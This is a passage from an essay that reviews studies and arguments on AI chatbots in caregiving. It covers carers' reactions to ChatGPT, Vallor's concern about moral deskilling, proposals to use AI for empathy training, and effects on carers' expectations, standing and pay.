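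Carers in a small British study were more critical. For *Words are not enough*, Vafafar, Joel-Edgar and colleagues (2026) held group sessions and interviews with ten carers, paid and unpaid, and seven mental health professionals, who tried an old version of ChatGPT. The carers valued its availability and how quickly it found resources. People who looked after neurodivergent relatives or clients also found its answers impersonal and often overwhelming. Those supporting bereaved people pointed out that someone in distress may be unable to keep rephrasing a question until the answer improves.

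One paid carer complained that the chatbot never asked afterwards, "Are you getting better?" She wanted the kind of follow-up the man's friend gives by asking on Friday how the operation went. Developers could easily add such a question, and newer chatbots remember more. Participants also felt the lack of silences and other signals that text can't carry, which are harder to supply.

Neither source measured whether carers became less exhausted or looked after anyone better. A chatbot may be a great help to a wife awake at 3 a.m. with nobody to ring, but it can't take a turn at the bedside so that she can sleep. Such relief is closer to the support Kittay thought society owed carers.

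### Vallor on what caring does for the carer

Shannon Vallor argues that a carer's work, which all these studies treat as a burden to reduce, is also how people learn to care. In *Carebots and Caregivers* (2011), she objects that people debating care robots had considered those who receive care but neglected what caring does for those who give it. She starts from Aristotle's view that we acquire virtues by practising them. Someone who nurses their father learns when he wants to talk and when he wants quiet, how to wash him without humiliating him, and how to stay patient when he is rude. If machines take over this work, fewer people will learn these things, and people will be less able to help in situations that machines can't handle. In a 2015 paper she calls this "moral deskilling", by analogy with craftsmen whose skills disappeared when factories automated their work.

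Vallor doesn't conclude that carers should refuse help. An exhausted carer may learn only resentment, and a machine that takes over some of her tasks could let her keep caring well. The argument therefore applies to some tasks much more than others. A doctor probably learns little about compassion from typing up blood pressure readings, but she may learn something from thinking about what a frightened patient needs to hear.

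In one of Tai-Seale's examples, a doctor rewrote much of the medical content of an AI draft but kept its friendly remarks about the patient's holiday weekend and trip to Thailand, the part Vallor would want her to write herself. Another doctor liked the drafts' empathic tone and said "it makes me feel better sending it". The drafts may have reminded this doctor how to be kind, or made it unnecessary to think about being kind.

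Feminist critics could reply that many women have had more than enough practice at caring. Vallor's argument better supports sharing the work among more people than leaving it with those who already do it. It also concerns the good of the carer, so the only reason it gives the man at 2 a.m. to prefer his friend's reply is that someone has to learn how to write one.

Moral deskilling is still a prediction, because none of these studies tested carers' empathy without AI both before and after a period of using it. Sharma's study came closest, but its volunteers' confidence is poor evidence of skill, since having a program correct them can make people feel more capable. Researchers could test the prediction by letting some volunteers use HAILEY for three months, taking it away, and comparing their replies with those of volunteers who never had it.

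### Using AI to train empathy

AI might also be able to teach the skills that Vallor fears it will erode. Landes and Everett, in *AI Should Develop Human Empathy, Not Replace It*, distinguish between people empathising with AI, AI appearing to empathise with people, and AI helping people to empathise with each other. They think the last deserves more attention. A language model could play a frightened patient for a nursing student to practise with, or ask the student follow-up questions about what she wrote after a difficult shift. Any empathy she developed would be real even though the patient was fictional.

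They base their case on methods that have worked without AI, such as role play among nursing students. They doubt that people would become more empathic just by chatting to a language model, because moral growth takes effort, which these models tend to reduce. Students might also take an AI trainer less seriously than a human one, and written exercises can't teach them to read a face or notice hesitation. Students could learn to say the right things without meaning them. A company might also train people to feel empathy for its products.

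Landes and Everett ask whether to use AI this way and answer with a qualified yes. They present no trial, so the benefits are a prediction, as is the harm Vallor fears. Much would depend on design. HAILEY could train a volunteer if it asked what the other person might be feeling and let her choose her own words, but a button that inserts the sentence for her gives her less reason to think.

### Expectations, pay and standing

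Comparing carers with tireless machines could raise some expectations and lower others. Earp and colleagues and Inzlicht and colleagues worry that people will come to expect too much of human carers. Emmer De Albuquerque Green, Macaskill and Steffeney, in *AI companies are adopting ‘care language’*, worry that people will expect too little of care, because they argue that the absence of a human being will seem more acceptable once we accept that technology can care. Both could happen in the same care home. A daughter used to instant answers from the home's chatbot might lose patience with a care assistant who is slow to reply, and also stop minding that nobody sat with her mother that afternoon.

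There is little direct evidence for either prediction. The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues concerned friends and family, not nurses, and its two chatbots were equally tireless. For employers, the best evidence is that doctors with AI tools saw more patients, but the studies don't establish whether managers asked them to. After 30 days with an AI scribe, clinicians were also more likely to agree that they could fit in an urgent patient, and a manager could easily turn that willingness into a target.

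Emmer De Albuquerque Green and colleagues also worry about the status of carers, most of whom are women and have long been undervalued. They think that companies that call their products caring may gain the moral authority of care while doing nothing for the people who provide it. Governments might then spend less on carers because AI seems to meet their needs. They accept that the same language could make care work more visible, and that AI can help carers if developers design it around their needs. They call for minimum standards, independent oversight and a say for carers in how companies build these products. They offer no data on whether care budgets have fallen because of AI.

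None of these studies measured carers' wages. Wright feared that robots could turn care into less skilled and worse-paid work, much of it spent tending machines. Pay could instead rise, because ageing populations need more carers and people may spend more on human company as other services become cheaper. In June 2026, OpenAI recommended helping workers who lose their jobs to AI move into care and other work that depends on human connection. If many did, care homes would fill their night shifts more easily but have less reason to raise wages.
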